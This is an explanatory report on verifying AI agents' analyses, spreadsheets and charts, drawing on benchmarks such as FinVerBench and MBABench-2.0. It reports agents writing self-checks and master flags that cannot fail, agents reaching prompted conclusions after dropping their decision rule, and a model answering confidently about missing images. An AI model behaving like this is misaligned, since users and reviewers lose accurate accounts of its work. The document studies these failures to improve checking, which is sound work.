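Gao and Xiao's 150 agents differed most on whether trading in an S&P 500 fund had grown between 2015 and 2024. Agents that measured trading in dollars found growth of about 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found a decline of about 4.6% a year. Both can be true if the share price rose. The choice between dollars and shares explained 95% of the variation between the agents' answers. Having the agents review each other's reports left the spread almost unchanged.

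All 150 agents also estimated the trend with the same type of regression. None calculated relative changes, the approach that 58% of the human teams in an earlier study had used. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged the agents' choice.

For *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) collected 4,946 analyses of three datasets by four language models. Even among the 67% that passed an AI audit of their methods, analyses of the same question reached opposite conclusions. Agents prompted to search for support for a hypothesis found it 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than agents told the hypothesis was implausible. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible made little difference. The audit removed many of the worst analyses, but some of the gap between prompts remained.

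Alizadeh and colleagues found that a prompt can change an AI agent's conclusion even when its estimates stay essentially the same. They ran Claude Code 20 times on a question about immigration, and it reported support for the hypothesis in 10% of the runs. When the prompt told it to select supporting results, that share rose to 90%. The agent had dropped the rule for turning estimates into a conclusion. A reviewer should therefore ask to see the prompt and write down, before the analysis, what result would count as support.

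Another test gives the agent data in which the right answer is known to be "no effect". In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) shuffled each column of a dataset separately, which destroys any relationship between the columns. They ran a Codex agent 100 times on the shuffled data and 100 times on the real data, with small changes to the question or the column names. Each time, the agent rated its answer from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

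Rewolinski and colleagues report that a "yes" was poorly supported in 6 of 11 datasets. In five of those six, the agent's average answer was already "no", so the main danger was relying on a single run that happened to say "yes". The sixth, about Californian schools, is more worrying because the average answer was 55.8, a weak "yes", but the answers for the real and shuffled data overlapped too much to trust it. A user who can't do 200 runs could still shuffle the data a few times. If the agent keeps finding an effect in the shuffled data, its finding in the real data means little.

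### Checks that agents write into their own workbooks

AI agents often add their own tests to a workbook, along with a master flag that shows "OK" if all pass. Poeltl and colleagues found that many of these tests do little more than confirm the agent's own calculations.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast was between the lowest and highest of those years. An average always falls in that range, so the check can't fail. If sales were 400, 420, 440, 460 and 480, the forecast would be 440 and would pass, even though sales grew every year and about 500 would be a more natural forecast. A useful check would compare the forecast with something outside the calculation, such as signed orders for the coming year.

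In another task, Grok 4.6 wrote this master flag:

`=IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30,"FAIL")=0,"OK","FAIL")`

The formula counts the cells that contain the word "FAIL" and shows "OK" if there are none. But if a test breaks and displays an error value such as #VALUE!, the formula doesn't count it. All 24 tests could be broken and the flag would still show "OK". The same fault appeared in dozens of workbooks by several agents. If each of the 24 cells contains a test, it is safer to count the passes:

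`=IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30,"OK")=24,"OK","FAIL")`

A broken test then leaves the count below 24, and the flag shows "FAIL".

Checks in statistical work can have similar faults. One of Gao and Xiao's agents built a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there shouldn't be one, but the real effect had contaminated the test's data. A separate reviewing agent caught the error. Otherwise, the test would have produced a plausible number that few readers would have had reason to question.

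### Planting errors to measure a check

If a check has never failed, the workbook may be correct or the check may be unable to fail. The tester can find out which by putting a known error in a copy of the workbook, as with a suspected balancing figure. To test the master flag, the tester only needs to type text into a cell that should contain a number, so that one of the tests displays #VALUE!, and see whether the flag reports a failure.

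Planting several types of error shows which ones each check can detect. The table covers four errors planted in the invented company's workbook. It compares the results of the balance check, run on the original inputs, with those of the test of repaying 5 more debt.

| Planted error | Balance check | Repaying 5 more |
|---|---|---|
| Closing cash typed as 85 | Missed | Found |
| Increase in receivables left out of cash flow | Found | Missed |
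| Debt repayment added to cash instead of subtracted | Found | Found |
| Repair booked as equipment | Missed | Missed |

Each check finds two of the four errors, and together they find three. Neither can find the misclassified repair, so this risk needs another check, such as reading the invoices. Running the same checks on a correct copy shows whether they also raise false alarms.

Planting a handful of errors gives only a rough estimate of a check's detection rate. A check that finds all 20 planted errors could have a true detection rate as low as 86%, because a check with that rate would find all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰).

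Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose a tester plants 20 errors, and a reviewer who doesn't know where they are finds 16 of them (80%) and 12 real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15, and about 3 remain. If real errors are harder to find and the reviewer catches only 60% of them, there were about 20, and about 8 remain.

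Real errors may well be harder to find than planted ones. Poeltl and colleagues tested the AI judge that grades the workbooks in MBABench-2.0 on examples with planted violations, which were unambiguous but not trivial to spot. The judge missed 3.4% of these violations, and its false positive rate was 0.3%. On 12 real workbooks graded by experts, it missed 11.1% of the violations the experts had found, and its false positive rate was 1.8%. The real sample was small, but the threefold difference in missed violations is a good reason to treat a detection rate from planted errors as optimistic. Planting errors that AI agents have actually made, such as a payment with the wrong sign or a total that leaves out the last row, should make the estimate more realistic.

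## Checking a chart against its data

A chart can be misleading even when its workbook passes every formula test. Making a chart involves choosing rows from a table, grouping them, setting an axis, drawing bars or lines and writing a caption, and each step can introduce an error. Once the table has been traced to its source, the checker reviews these steps in order.

### From the table to the caption

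Suppose an AI agent has charted the 80-room hotel's bookings.

| Stage | What can go wrong | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Data selection | The chart counts bookings made, but the owner asked about completed stays | Compare the table and column names with the request |
| Filtering | A filter drops every stay with a blank in one column | Count the rows before and after each filter |
| Aggregation | The chart averages twelve monthly prices as if every month had the same number of guests | Recompute from the raw rows |
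| Scale | The axis starts above zero, or the months are out of order | Read the first value on the axis and the steps between values |
| Marks | A bar's height doesn't match its value | Measure the bar |
| Labels | The legend swaps two colours | Match one bar of each colour to its row in the table |
| Caption | "Demand is growing", when only the price rose | Work out what the table would have to show |

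Counting rows is quick and finds many filtering errors. The hotel's table has 20,440 occupied room-nights, one per row, and the chart compares nights booked direct with nights booked through a website. The agent's filters keep 8,900 rows marked "direct" and 10,300 marked "website", 19,200 in total. The other 1,240 are marked "web", because one receptionist abbreviated the word. As a result, the bar for website bookings is about 11% too short, which a reader couldn't tell from the chart alone.

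An AI agent can save much of this information as it works. The chart-making system in *Generating Statistical Charts with Validation-Driven LLM Workflows* (2026) records the variables, filters, aggregations and row counts behind each chart. Users can ask an agent for the same record, but it only helps if someone reads it.

### Reading values back from the picture

The full procedure has five steps:

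1. Obtain the table behind the chart, and the code or chart settings that produced it.
2. Recompute the totals, averages or percentages from the raw rows, without reusing the chart's code.
3. Read several values back from the bars, points or lines in the finished picture.
4. Compare these readings with the recomputed values.
5. Turn the caption's claim into a calculation and see whether the table supports it.

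For the third step, the checker needs two labelled values on the axis. If the values *v*₁ and *v*₂ are at heights *h*₁ and *h*₂ in the image, a bar that ends at height *h* has the value:

*v* = *v*₁ + (*h* − *h*₁) × (*v*₂ − *v*₁) ÷ (*h*₂ − *h*₁)

Suppose that in the retailer's chart of sales by region, in thousands of dollars, 0 on the axis is 40 pixels from the bottom of the image and 100 is at 240 pixels. If the bar for the east ends at 140 pixels, it is 100 pixels tall. Since 200 pixels represent 100 on the axis, the bar's value is 100 × 100 ÷ 200 = 50, which matches the ledger. One pixel represents $500, so this method is precise enough to distinguish 50 from last year's 45, but not from 50.2.

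The formula assumes a linear axis. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios, the point halfway between 10 and 1,000 is 100, not 505.

Useful values to read are the largest and smallest, those for the first and last periods, and at least one from each series. A checker who has the code can also change one number in a copy of the table and redraw the chart. If the matching bar doesn't change, its value was typed into the code instead of being read from the table.

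### OpenAI's GPT-5 launch charts

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in a livestream on 7 August 2025, some bars in its charts didn't match their labels. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) points out that a bar labelled 69.1% was the same height as one labelled 30.8%, and that a bar labelled 52.8% was taller than the one for 69.1%. In another chart, about deception, the bar for 50.0 was shorter than the one for 47.4.

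The first chart compared scores on a coding benchmark. According to Futurism's *Off the Charts*, GPT-5 scored 52.8%, but its bar was nearly twice as tall as the bar for the older model o3, which scored 69.1%. GPT-4o scored 30.8%.

The available evidence suggests that people, not AI, caused the chart errors. Futurism notes that OpenAI had not confirmed using GPT-5 to make the charts. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that "people were working late and were very tired".

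Any viewer could find these internal inconsistencies by comparing two bars with their labels. Checking which data were selected takes more reading. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, but according to a note, all runs used a fixed subset of 477. GPT-5's score on the full set would be about 71.5% if it failed all 23 missing tasks and about 76.1% if it solved them all. The subset is fine for comparing OpenAI's models with each other, since they all had the same tasks, but a chart that put 74.9% next to a rival's score on all 500 would need a warning.

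### Tufte's lie factor

Edward Tufte, a statistician who writes about the design of charts, argued that the size of what a reader sees should be proportional to the numbers. datavis.ca's *The Lie Factor* gives his measure of how far a chart departs from this:

lie factor = size of the effect in the graphic ÷ size of the effect in the data

A faithful chart has a lie factor of 1. Suppose a chart shows the values 50 and 52 as bars on an axis that starts at 48:

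- real difference: (52 − 50) ÷ 50 = 4%
- heights of the bars: 50 − 48 = 2 and 52 − 48 = 4
- difference in the graphic: (4 − 2) ÷ 2 = 100%
- lie factor: 100% ÷ 4% = 25

Tufte's example is a newspaper graphic of US fuel-economy standards. The standard rose from 18 to 27.5 miles per gallon, or 53%, while the graphic showed an increase of 783%, which gives a lie factor of about 14.8.

For bars on a shortened axis, there is a simple formula. If the axis starts at *a* and the comparison is between a bar with value *x* and another with value *y*, the difference in the graphic is (*y* − *x*) ÷ (*x* − *a*) and the real difference is (*y* − *x*) ÷ *x*. Dividing one by the other removes *y*:

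lie factor = *x* ÷ (*x* − *a*)

The lie factor therefore depends on which bar the reader starts from. If the same chart has a third bar at 60, comparing it with the first bar gives 50 ÷ 2 = 25, but comparing it with the second gives 52 ÷ 4 = 13.

Lebedev objects to this in *Computing Lie Factor by Dividing Percentages*, on Tufte's website. In his example, a graphic shows data of 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 8 and 12. The lie factor is 7 for the first two values and 5.5 for the first and last, although the graphic shows both later values at four times their true size. Another reader defends Tufte and says the answer depends on what "size of effect" means.

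The objection seems valid but limited. In the example of 50 and 52, the taller bar is 2 times the height of the shorter one when it should be 1.04 times, so relative to the shorter bar it is about 1.9 times as tall as it should be. That sounds much milder than a lie factor of 25, though both numbers describe the same chart. A checker who reports the problem should probably give the two percentages, 100% and 4%, and use the lie factor only to find charts that may be misleading.

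The factor can also be below 1. In the GPT-5 chart, 69.1 is 124% more than 30.8, but the bars were equally tall, so the lie factor was 0. The factor is above 1 when a designer scales both the height and the width of an icon in proportion to a value. If the value doubles, the icon's area quadruples, so the graphic shows a 300% increase for a real increase of 100%, a lie factor of 3.

### When an axis may start above zero

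Readers compare bars by their length, so a bar chart's axis should normally start at zero. In a line chart, readers mostly look at the line's slope, and starting the axis at zero can hide an important change. A patient whose temperature rises from 36.8°C to 39.5°C has a fever, but on an axis from 0 to 40 the line looks almost flat.

Tufte himself accepts this exception. For charts of change over time, he advises designers to "use a baseline that shows the data, not the zero point" (quoted in Nightingale's *The Lie Factor and the Baseline Paradox*). The same article gives a lie factor of around 110 for one line chart of global temperature.

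A lie factor means very little for temperature, because zero is arbitrary in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. If the axis of the patient's chart starts at 36°C, the lie factor is 36.8 ÷ 0.8 = 46. Relabelling the same chart in Fahrenheit changes the lie factor to 98.24 ÷ 1.44, or about 68.

A shortened axis can still mislead in a line chart by making ordinary variation look like a trend. If the hotel's occupancy usually moves by five percentage points from month to month, a rise from 70% to 71% is within the normal range, but it looks like a surge on an axis from 69% to 72%. The checker should compare the change in the chart with the usual variation, which may require data from a longer period than the chart covers. An axis can also be too wide, as in the fever example, and a designer who uses one to hide a change can defend it by saying that the axis starts at zero.

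If small differences between bars matter, the designer can chart the differences themselves. For example, a single bar with a value of 2, starting from zero, accurately shows the gap between 50 and 52.

### A faithful chart of the wrong comparison

A chart can draw its table perfectly, on an axis that starts at zero, and still lead the owner to a wrong decision. Suppose the hotel's owner wants to know whether guests who book direct pay more for the same kind of stay than guests who book through a website. The agent's chart has two bars, $132 a night for direct bookings and $118 for the website, and the caption says that direct guests pay 12% more. The raw bookings are:

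| | Direct | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Summer nights | 800 at $140 | 200 at $150 |
| Winter nights | 200 at $100 | 800 at $110 |
| **Average price per night** | **$132** | **$118** |

Both averages and the 12% are correct. But website guests paid $10 more than direct guests in both summer and winter. The direct average is higher only because most direct guests came in summer, when every room costs more. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

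Reading values back from the bars and recomputing the averages would both confirm the chart, so neither check can find this problem. The checker has to ask what else differs between the groups and split the table by it. If the owner had asked how much an average direct booking brought in last year, $132 would be the right figure and the chart would be fine.

### How well AI systems make charts

Published tests of AI-made charts vary in how much they check. *Evaluating LLMs for Visualization Generation and Understanding* (2025) asked four language models for code to draw 24 types of chart. GPT-4o produced about 95% of them and GPT-3.5 79%. Most failures involved uncommon types. For example, GPT-3.5 drew a pyramid chart when asked for a bullet chart (a bar measured against a target). These results show that the models could draw the requested type of chart, but not that they plotted the data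 correctly.

Suleymanli, Lageweg and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts*, also tested how charts handled their data. They wrote 25 requests that could be answered using seven tables from Statistics Netherlands. People graded each chart on 22 yes-or-no questions about its appearance, its code and its handling of the data. The table gives scores out of 10 for five of the eleven set-ups.

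| | Appearance | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 5.95 | 8.00 | 4.86 |
| GPT-4o | 6.20 | 7.94 | 6.00 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6.90 | 8.23 | 6.69 |
| o1-High | 7.50 | 8.97 | 7.37 |
| Claude 3.7 with a feedback loop | 8.90 | 9.83 | 9.43 |

All eight models that worked in a single attempt scored lowest on data. They used the wrong filters, grouped rows incorrectly or picked the wrong columns. The tables stored dates as text, and some models plotted the dates without converting them, which put the time axis out of order.

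One request was for the number of newborn boys and girls by region in the Caribbean Netherlands. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 grouped the births by year, and Claude 3.5 drew a single average for the whole territory. Only o1-High compared the regions. Each of the three wrong charts could match its table of aggregates exactly, so a checker would have to compare the grouping with the request.

The grading penalized such errors lightly. The Claude 3.5 chart, which had no regions, still earned 19 of the 22 points because its code ran, its labels were clear and its columns were right. A data score of 9.43 out of 10 therefore doesn't mean that 94% of the charts answered the question.

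The feedback loop let Claude 3.7 look at its chart and revise it over up to 25 steps. Suleymanli and colleagues credit the loop with a dramatic improvement, but they didn't test Claude 3.7 without it, so some of the gain may come from the newer model. It is also unclear how often the charts used the intended table. In the single-attempt tests, a search program chose the table, and it ranked the intended one first for only 9 of the 25 requests. Suleymanli and colleagues consider most of the other tables it chose good alternatives, but someone who needs a particular official series should still check the table's name.

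Looking at the rendered chart seems worthwhile. In *Generating Statistical Charts with Validation-Driven LLM Workflows*, many first drafts had overlapping points, unreadable axes or ambiguous colours and symbols, and some of these faults couldn't be seen in the code or the data. The paper's workflow allows three rounds of corrections and discards a chart that still needs fixing after the third.

### How well AI systems spot misleading charts

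AI systems can also look for faults in charts. *MisVisFix* (2025) summarises an early test in which versions of GPT-4 detected misleading features with moderate accuracy, and did much better when the prompt defined the possible faults.

*Is this chart lying to me?* (Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues, 2025) introduces a much larger test, Misviz, made up of 2,604 real charts from the web. About 69% of them are misleading, and the set covers 12 design faults, such as shortened axes, 3D effects and unevenly spaced values. The most common fault, found in 32% of the charts, is sizes that don't match the labels, as in OpenAI's launch charts.

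| | GPT-4.1 | o3 | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading charts detected | 94% | 90% | 20% |
| Flagged charts that were misleading | 85% | 87% | 63% |
| Misleading charts with exactly the right faults named | 54% | 59% | 7% |

The two AI models have high detection rates, but the table implies that GPT-4.1 also flagged about 38% of the sound charts, and o3 about 31%. As with formulas, most alarms in ordinary work would therefore be false. If 10 of a report's 100 charts were misleading, GPT-4.1 would raise about 44 alarms, 35 of them false.

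The fixed rules test the values and positions along a chart's axes. They did badly because they relied on another program to read the axes from the image, and that program often failed on real charts. On computer-generated charts with the true axis data supplied, the same rules detected 52% of the misleading charts, and over 99% of their alarms were correct. They cover only six of the faults. Rules of this kind are a quick first check for someone who has the original chart file, which contains the true axis settings.

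Tonglet and colleagues also examined 30 of GPT-4.1's errors on real charts. In 14 of them, the model misapplied the definition of a fault, for example by reporting two vertical axes when the chart just had two lines. In 10, it misjudged the size of a bar or slice, which it must measure accurately to find bars that don't match their labels.

Both AI models are now old, and newer ones may do much better. Tonglet and colleagues mention a prompt that reached high accuracy on part of an earlier collection of charts. More fundamentally, Misviz leaves out charts that break no design rule and mislead only through the claim attached to them. The chart of direct and website bookings misleads this way, so even a perfect score on Misviz wouldn't show that a system could find its fault.

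Misleading charts also affect AI systems that answer questions about them. In *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on such charts fell on average to the level of random guessing. Two of the six remedies they tested worked, raising accuracy by up to 19.6 percentage points. One was to answer from a table of the chart's values, and the other was to redraw the chart. People can use the same remedies, and if they have the original table, they don't have to rely on a program to read the values from the image.

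### Figures and captions in AI-written research

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) argues that the checks on figures made by AI research agents are weak. Programs that inspect a finished figure mostly judge whether it is readable and plausible. They don't recompute the values from the data, so a bar of the wrong height can pass if it looks tidy. Measures of visual similarity can also miss errors when an AI system edits an existing chart, because a small visual change can alter the number that a bar represents.

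Ding and colleagues also found that 83% of 24 such systems release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. A reader can therefore often see how an agent drew a figure but not regenerate the numbers in it.

Ding and colleagues cite research in which a strong language model's ratings of captions agreed with expert rankings better than non-experts' ratings did. But the ratings measured how helpful a caption was to readers, not whether it was true. Ding and colleagues also call it circular to test accuracy by having models from the same family write and judge the captions. A caption that says occupancy rose all year could be fluent and score well even if the line in the chart falls in August.

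Using a model from another company might reduce shared errors, but that model would still be comparing the caption with an image of the chart. It is safer to split the caption into separate claims and check each one by calculating from the table. For example, checking "Occupancy rose every month" over twelve months takes eleven subtractions, and one negative result is enough to reject the claim.

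Having an AI system read a chart back is a useful check only if the system reads the chart accurately. Ding and colleagues cite tests in which leading models invented answers to questions about things the chart didn't contain. In a more extreme test, reported in its GPT-5 launch post, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. Its o3 model still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI ran this test on its own models, but anyone can try a similar one by asking the system they use for a value from a chart without attaching the chart.

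## Using fixed rules and AI systems as checkers

Someone who has to review a thousand workbooks or sets of financial statements will want software to do a first pass. The software can apply programmed rules, use a language model to assess each item, or do both.

| Checker | What it receives | What it decides | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed rules | Labelled figures or cells | Whether each listed relation holds | Errors that no rule covers |
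| Language model | The output as text or an image, with instructions | Whether anything looks wrong | Errors like those it makes itself |
| Combination | Both | Rules settle exact relations, and the model looks for other problems | Errors that leave no trace in the material supplied |

FinVerBench, which Panda published in May 2026, tested rules and language models on the same financial statements.

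### How FinVerBench plants its errors

Panda took figures from the XBRL filings of 43 large US companies and confirmed that the basic identities held in each set. A program then made faulty copies by changing one figure in each, usually by 0.5% to 20%. For example, $532 million might become $534.66 million.

The statements are simplified. They average 37 current-year figures per set and leave out many smaller lines. In 119 of the faulty copies, the changed figure doesn't appear in the displayed statements, so no reader could find the error. Panda excluded these cases when scoring the language models.

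### Fifteen rules or thirty

The rule checker tested 15 relations and found 1,026 of the 1,942 planted errors (52.8%). It flagged none of the 43 correct sets, but this was guaranteed because Panda used only relations that hold exactly in those sets.

| Type of planted error | Found by the rules |
|---|---|
| Broken link between two statements | 738 of 738 (100%) |
| Change to any single figure | 55 of 172 (32%) |
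| Wrong sum within a statement | 160 of 516 (31%) |
| Mismatch with the previous year | 73 of 516 (14%) |

The rules covered every link between statements that the program could break. They did badly on sums because the displayed lines often don't add up to the total even in a correct set of statements, so there is no exact relation to test.

The size of an error hardly affected whether the rules caught it. A rule catches even a 0.5% change in a figure it covers, but a 20% change gets through if no rule covers the figure. Size starts to matter once the checker allows a tolerance. The rules found 38.6% of the errors with a tolerance of 1%, and only 21.5% with a tolerance of 5%.

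A failed rule check also doesn't show which figure is wrong. If net income is 50 on the income statement and 52 on the cash flow statement, either could be wrong. The checker identified the incorrect figure for 62.6% of the errors it found.

Panda then widened the checker to 30 relations. It now found every error but also flagged all 43 correct sets. One added rule required equipment spending to equal total cash flow from investing. Companies also buy other businesses and securities, so the two figures could differ by more than 1,000% in correct statements.

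### Fourteen language-model runs

Panda gave language models 105 of the sets, 43 correct and 62 with an error. The prompt listed relations to check step by step and included an instruction to ignore small rounding differences. Fourteen runs were complete. A fifteenth, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, doesn't count because 40 of its 108 requests failed.

| Checker | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
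| 15 rules | 52% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% |

Nine of the fourteen runs flagged 95% to 100% of the correct statements. The seven models in the last row reported an error every time, so their perfect detection rate doesn't show whether they can find one.

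Newer models weren't better checkers. Claude Sonnet 4 cleared every correct set, while its successor, Sonnet 4.6, cleared none. Anyone who relies on an AI checker should therefore retest it on known cases whenever its underlying model changes.

### Why the models flagged correct statements

The models' arithmetic was usually right. On Cisco's correct statements, GPT-4.1 added cash, receivables and inventory and got $18.2 billion. Total current assets were $35.0 billion, and it reported the $16.8 billion difference as an error, but the total includes other current assets, such as prepaid expenses, that the simplified statement leaves out. On Amazon's statements, it subtracted tax from income before tax, got $60.9 billion, and flagged the mismatch with net income of $77.7 billion. Omitted lines explained that gap too.

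Panda checked all 41 of GPT-4.1's false alarms and found that 39 were of this kind, a real difference with a harmless explanation. The model cleared only two companies, UPS and Berkshire Hathaway, whose visible lines happened to roughly add up. Panda didn't count the causes for the other models but describes the false alarms of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as similar.

A calculator wouldn't have helped these models, because it would have given the same $16.8 billion. The mistake was to treat an omitted line as a contradiction, and the 30 rules produced the same error. This is a little disappointing, since the hope was that language models would detect when a rule doesn't apply.

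The problem was partly the prompt, whose checklist asked whether cash, receivables and inventory equal total current assets, as if no other current assets existed. Panda has written a version that tells the model not to assume that the visible lines are complete, but hasn't yet compared models on it. The checklist can't be the whole explanation, because MiniMax M2.5 also flagged every correct set under two other prompts, one of which just asked for any inconsistencies.

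### Why rounding lowered the detection rate

Claude Sonnet 4's score of 100% overstates its ability to detect errors. The companies report in whole thousands or millions, so a planted figure of $534.66 million stands out. Some of the model's explanations mentioned the unusual decimals.

Panda therefore rounded the planted figures to match the rest, so that $534.66 million became $535 million, and reran the test. The detection rate fell from 100% to 79%, or 49 of the 62 errors, still without a false alarm. Without the decimals, the model had to find something that the figure contradicted. Qwen 3 235B's rate fell from 94% to 84%, while Llama 4 Maverick's stayed at 66%.

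The 79% figure is more realistic but may still be too high. The filings are public and were probably in the training data, so a model might remember the correct figure instead of working out that the displayed one is wrong. Panda can't rule this out. Also, each faulty set contains only one random change, whereas someone who inflates revenue on purpose will usually adjust other figures to fit.

### One flag in three

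A false positive rate of 0% on 43 correct sets doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Panda gives an upper confidence bound of 8.2%. When a checker raises no false alarms on *n* correct cases, the usual formula for this bound (the Wilson interval at 95% confidence) reduces to:

upper bound = 3.84 ÷ (*n* + 3.84)

With *n* = 43, the bound is 3.84 ÷ 46.84 = 8.2%. To lower it to 1%, the checker would have to clear about 380 correct sets without a false alarm.

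The difference matters a lot when errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer has 1,000 sets of statements, 50 of them wrong, and the checker finds 79% of the errors.

| | False positive rate 0% | False positive rate 2% | False positive rate 8.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sets flagged | 39.5 of 50 | 39.5 of 50 | 39.5 of 50 |
| Correct sets flagged | 0 of 950 | 19 of 950 | 77.9 of 950 |
| Share of flags that are right | 100% | 68% | 34% |

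At the upper bound, about one flag in three is right. All three columns are compatible with Panda's results, so the study does not establish whether a flag from the best checker would be nearly conclusive or probably wrong. GPT-4.1 has a false positive rate of 95%, so about one in twenty of its flags would be right, no better than picking sets at random.

Even with the figures in the pessimistic column, the checker is useful if someone follows up on its flags. The reviewer would examine about 117 sets instead of 1,000 and find about 40 of the 50 errors. At 15 minutes per set, this would take 29 hours instead of 250. About 10 errors would remain among the 883 sets that the checker cleared.

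These calculations use one prompt and a model that is now well out of date. A current model with a better prompt might do far better, but it would need testing on correct statements as well as faulty ones.

### How reliable is the AI judge in MBABench-2.0?

Many requirements for a workbook, such as clear row labels, can't be written as exact rules, so MBABench-2.0 uses an AI judge built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of its criteria. Poeltl and colleagues had the judge grade 218 constructed workbooks three times each, and 98.2% of its verdicts were correct.

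It did worse on the 12 real workbooks that experts had also graded. It agreed with the experts on 96.4% of the 1,152 verdicts but missed 11.1% of the violations.

The published rates imply that these workbooks contained about 220 violations, and that the judge missed about 25 of them and raised about 17 false alarms. The overall accuracy sounds better than this because the workbooks met most of the criteria, so a judge that approved everything would have been right about 81% of the time.

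An ordinary checker would probably miss more, because the judge receives a correct solution to every task, which a reviewer of real work doesn't have. Poeltl and colleagues also adjusted the judge's set-up after early runs on constructed examples, which may have raised its score on them. A separate program compares the final answers with the correct ones, so these error rates mostly concern how the workbook is built.

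The judge also reads the workbook as text and doesn't run it. It has to reason from the formulas to decide whether the model would still work if revenue were halved, while a person with the file open can make that change and check the results.

The AI judge's verdicts vary between runs. When Poeltl and colleagues had it grade 90 workbooks three times, it gave the same verdict each time on 90% of the criteria. That is about the level of agreement expected if its mistakes were random in each run, so taking the majority of three verdicts may remove some of them. On the constructed cases, the majority verdict was right for 217 of the 218 workbooks.

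### Asking a model to check its own work

The simplest AI check is to ask the agent that built a workbook whether the workbook is correct. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that language models often fail to correct errors in their own output, even when they can correct the same errors in outside text. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 open-source models without special training in reasoning. This is roughly the share of errors that the models could correct in outside text but did not correct in their own.

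Models can find errors in their own answers. *Self-Correction Bench* reports that making a model continue its answer with a word like "But" or "However" can be enough to trigger a correction. The paper suggests that models rarely start correcting themselves unprompted because they seldom see such corrections in training.

A simple remedy would be to open a new session and give the model the finished workbook as if someone else had made it. *Cross-Context Review* proposes this, although it doesn't directly measure whether the blind spot disappears. The check takes little effort, so it is worth doing anyway. But a new session can't supply knowledge the model lacks, and the model may misread the request in the same way again.

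Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 open models as checkers of their own answers, of answers from models in the same family (such as two sizes of Llama 3) and of answers from other families. They measured what they call verifier gain:

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right. One checker accepts 54 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, so 73% of the answers it accepts are right (54 of 74), a gain of 13 percentage points over using no checker. A second checker also accepts 54 of the right answers but accepts 30 of the wrong ones, so only 64% are right (54 of 84), a gain of 4 points.

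Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when models checked their own answers and the largest when they checked answers from another model family. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own answers resembled those of the model they were checking. Models with stronger reasoning gained least from checking themselves, perhaps because they already do so while they work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and in 1% to 2% of Llama 3's.

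Checking helped most in mathematics and logic, where it can be much easier than solving. A completed Sudoku, for example, takes a minute to check even if it took hours to solve. For questions of fact, the checker needs the same knowledge as the solver. By analogy, an AI checker should be more useful for testing whether a debt schedule adds up than for deciding whether a repair counts as equipment.

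Workbooks will probably show gains too, but not of the same size, because none of these models was very large and the tasks had short, definite answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) provides similar evidence. On all seven of its benchmarks, agreement among models of different families identified right answers better than a single model judging its own.

FinVerBench shows where this fails. The seven models that flagged all 105 sets come from four companies. A majority vote of the fourteen runs would have wrongly flagged at least 41 of the 43 correct statements. As with independent rebuilds, models from different companies can share an error, and here the prompt encouraged it.

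### Do AI judges favour their own work?

A model might also accept its own wrong answers because it favours its own writing (self-preference), but the evidence is mixed. *UDA* (2025) found that, compared with other judges, some models overrated their own answers and others underrated them, with differences from −38% to +90% on one set of questions. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on a medical benchmark, Google's Gemma models tended to overrate other Gemma models, while Meta's Llama models showed no strong preference.

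Much of a model's apparent bias towards its own answers may come from uncertainty. A model that got a question wrong is often unsure which answer is right, so it will sometimes choose a wrong one, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two effects by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Only the extra votes the judge gives its own answer, compared with the replacement, count as self-preference.

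Across nine datasets and 16 models, most of them old, Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to uncertainty. On one set of open-ended questions, a small Llama 3.1 model preferred its own answer 39.1% of the time when that answer was worse. After correcting for uncertainty, the extra preference was only 6.8 percentage points. For a Gemma 2 model, the rate was 43.5% and the corrected preference was 22.9 points, which is still large.

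Poeltl and colleagues tested for self-preference in spreadsheet grading by having Claude Fable 5.1 regrade work that the GPT-based judge had scored. Under the GPT-based judge, an agent using Fable 5.1 scored 11.28 points lower than one using GPT-6 Astra. If Fable favoured its own work, its grading should have narrowed the gap. Under Fable's grading the gap was 11.58 points, and the 0.30-point change is well within chance.

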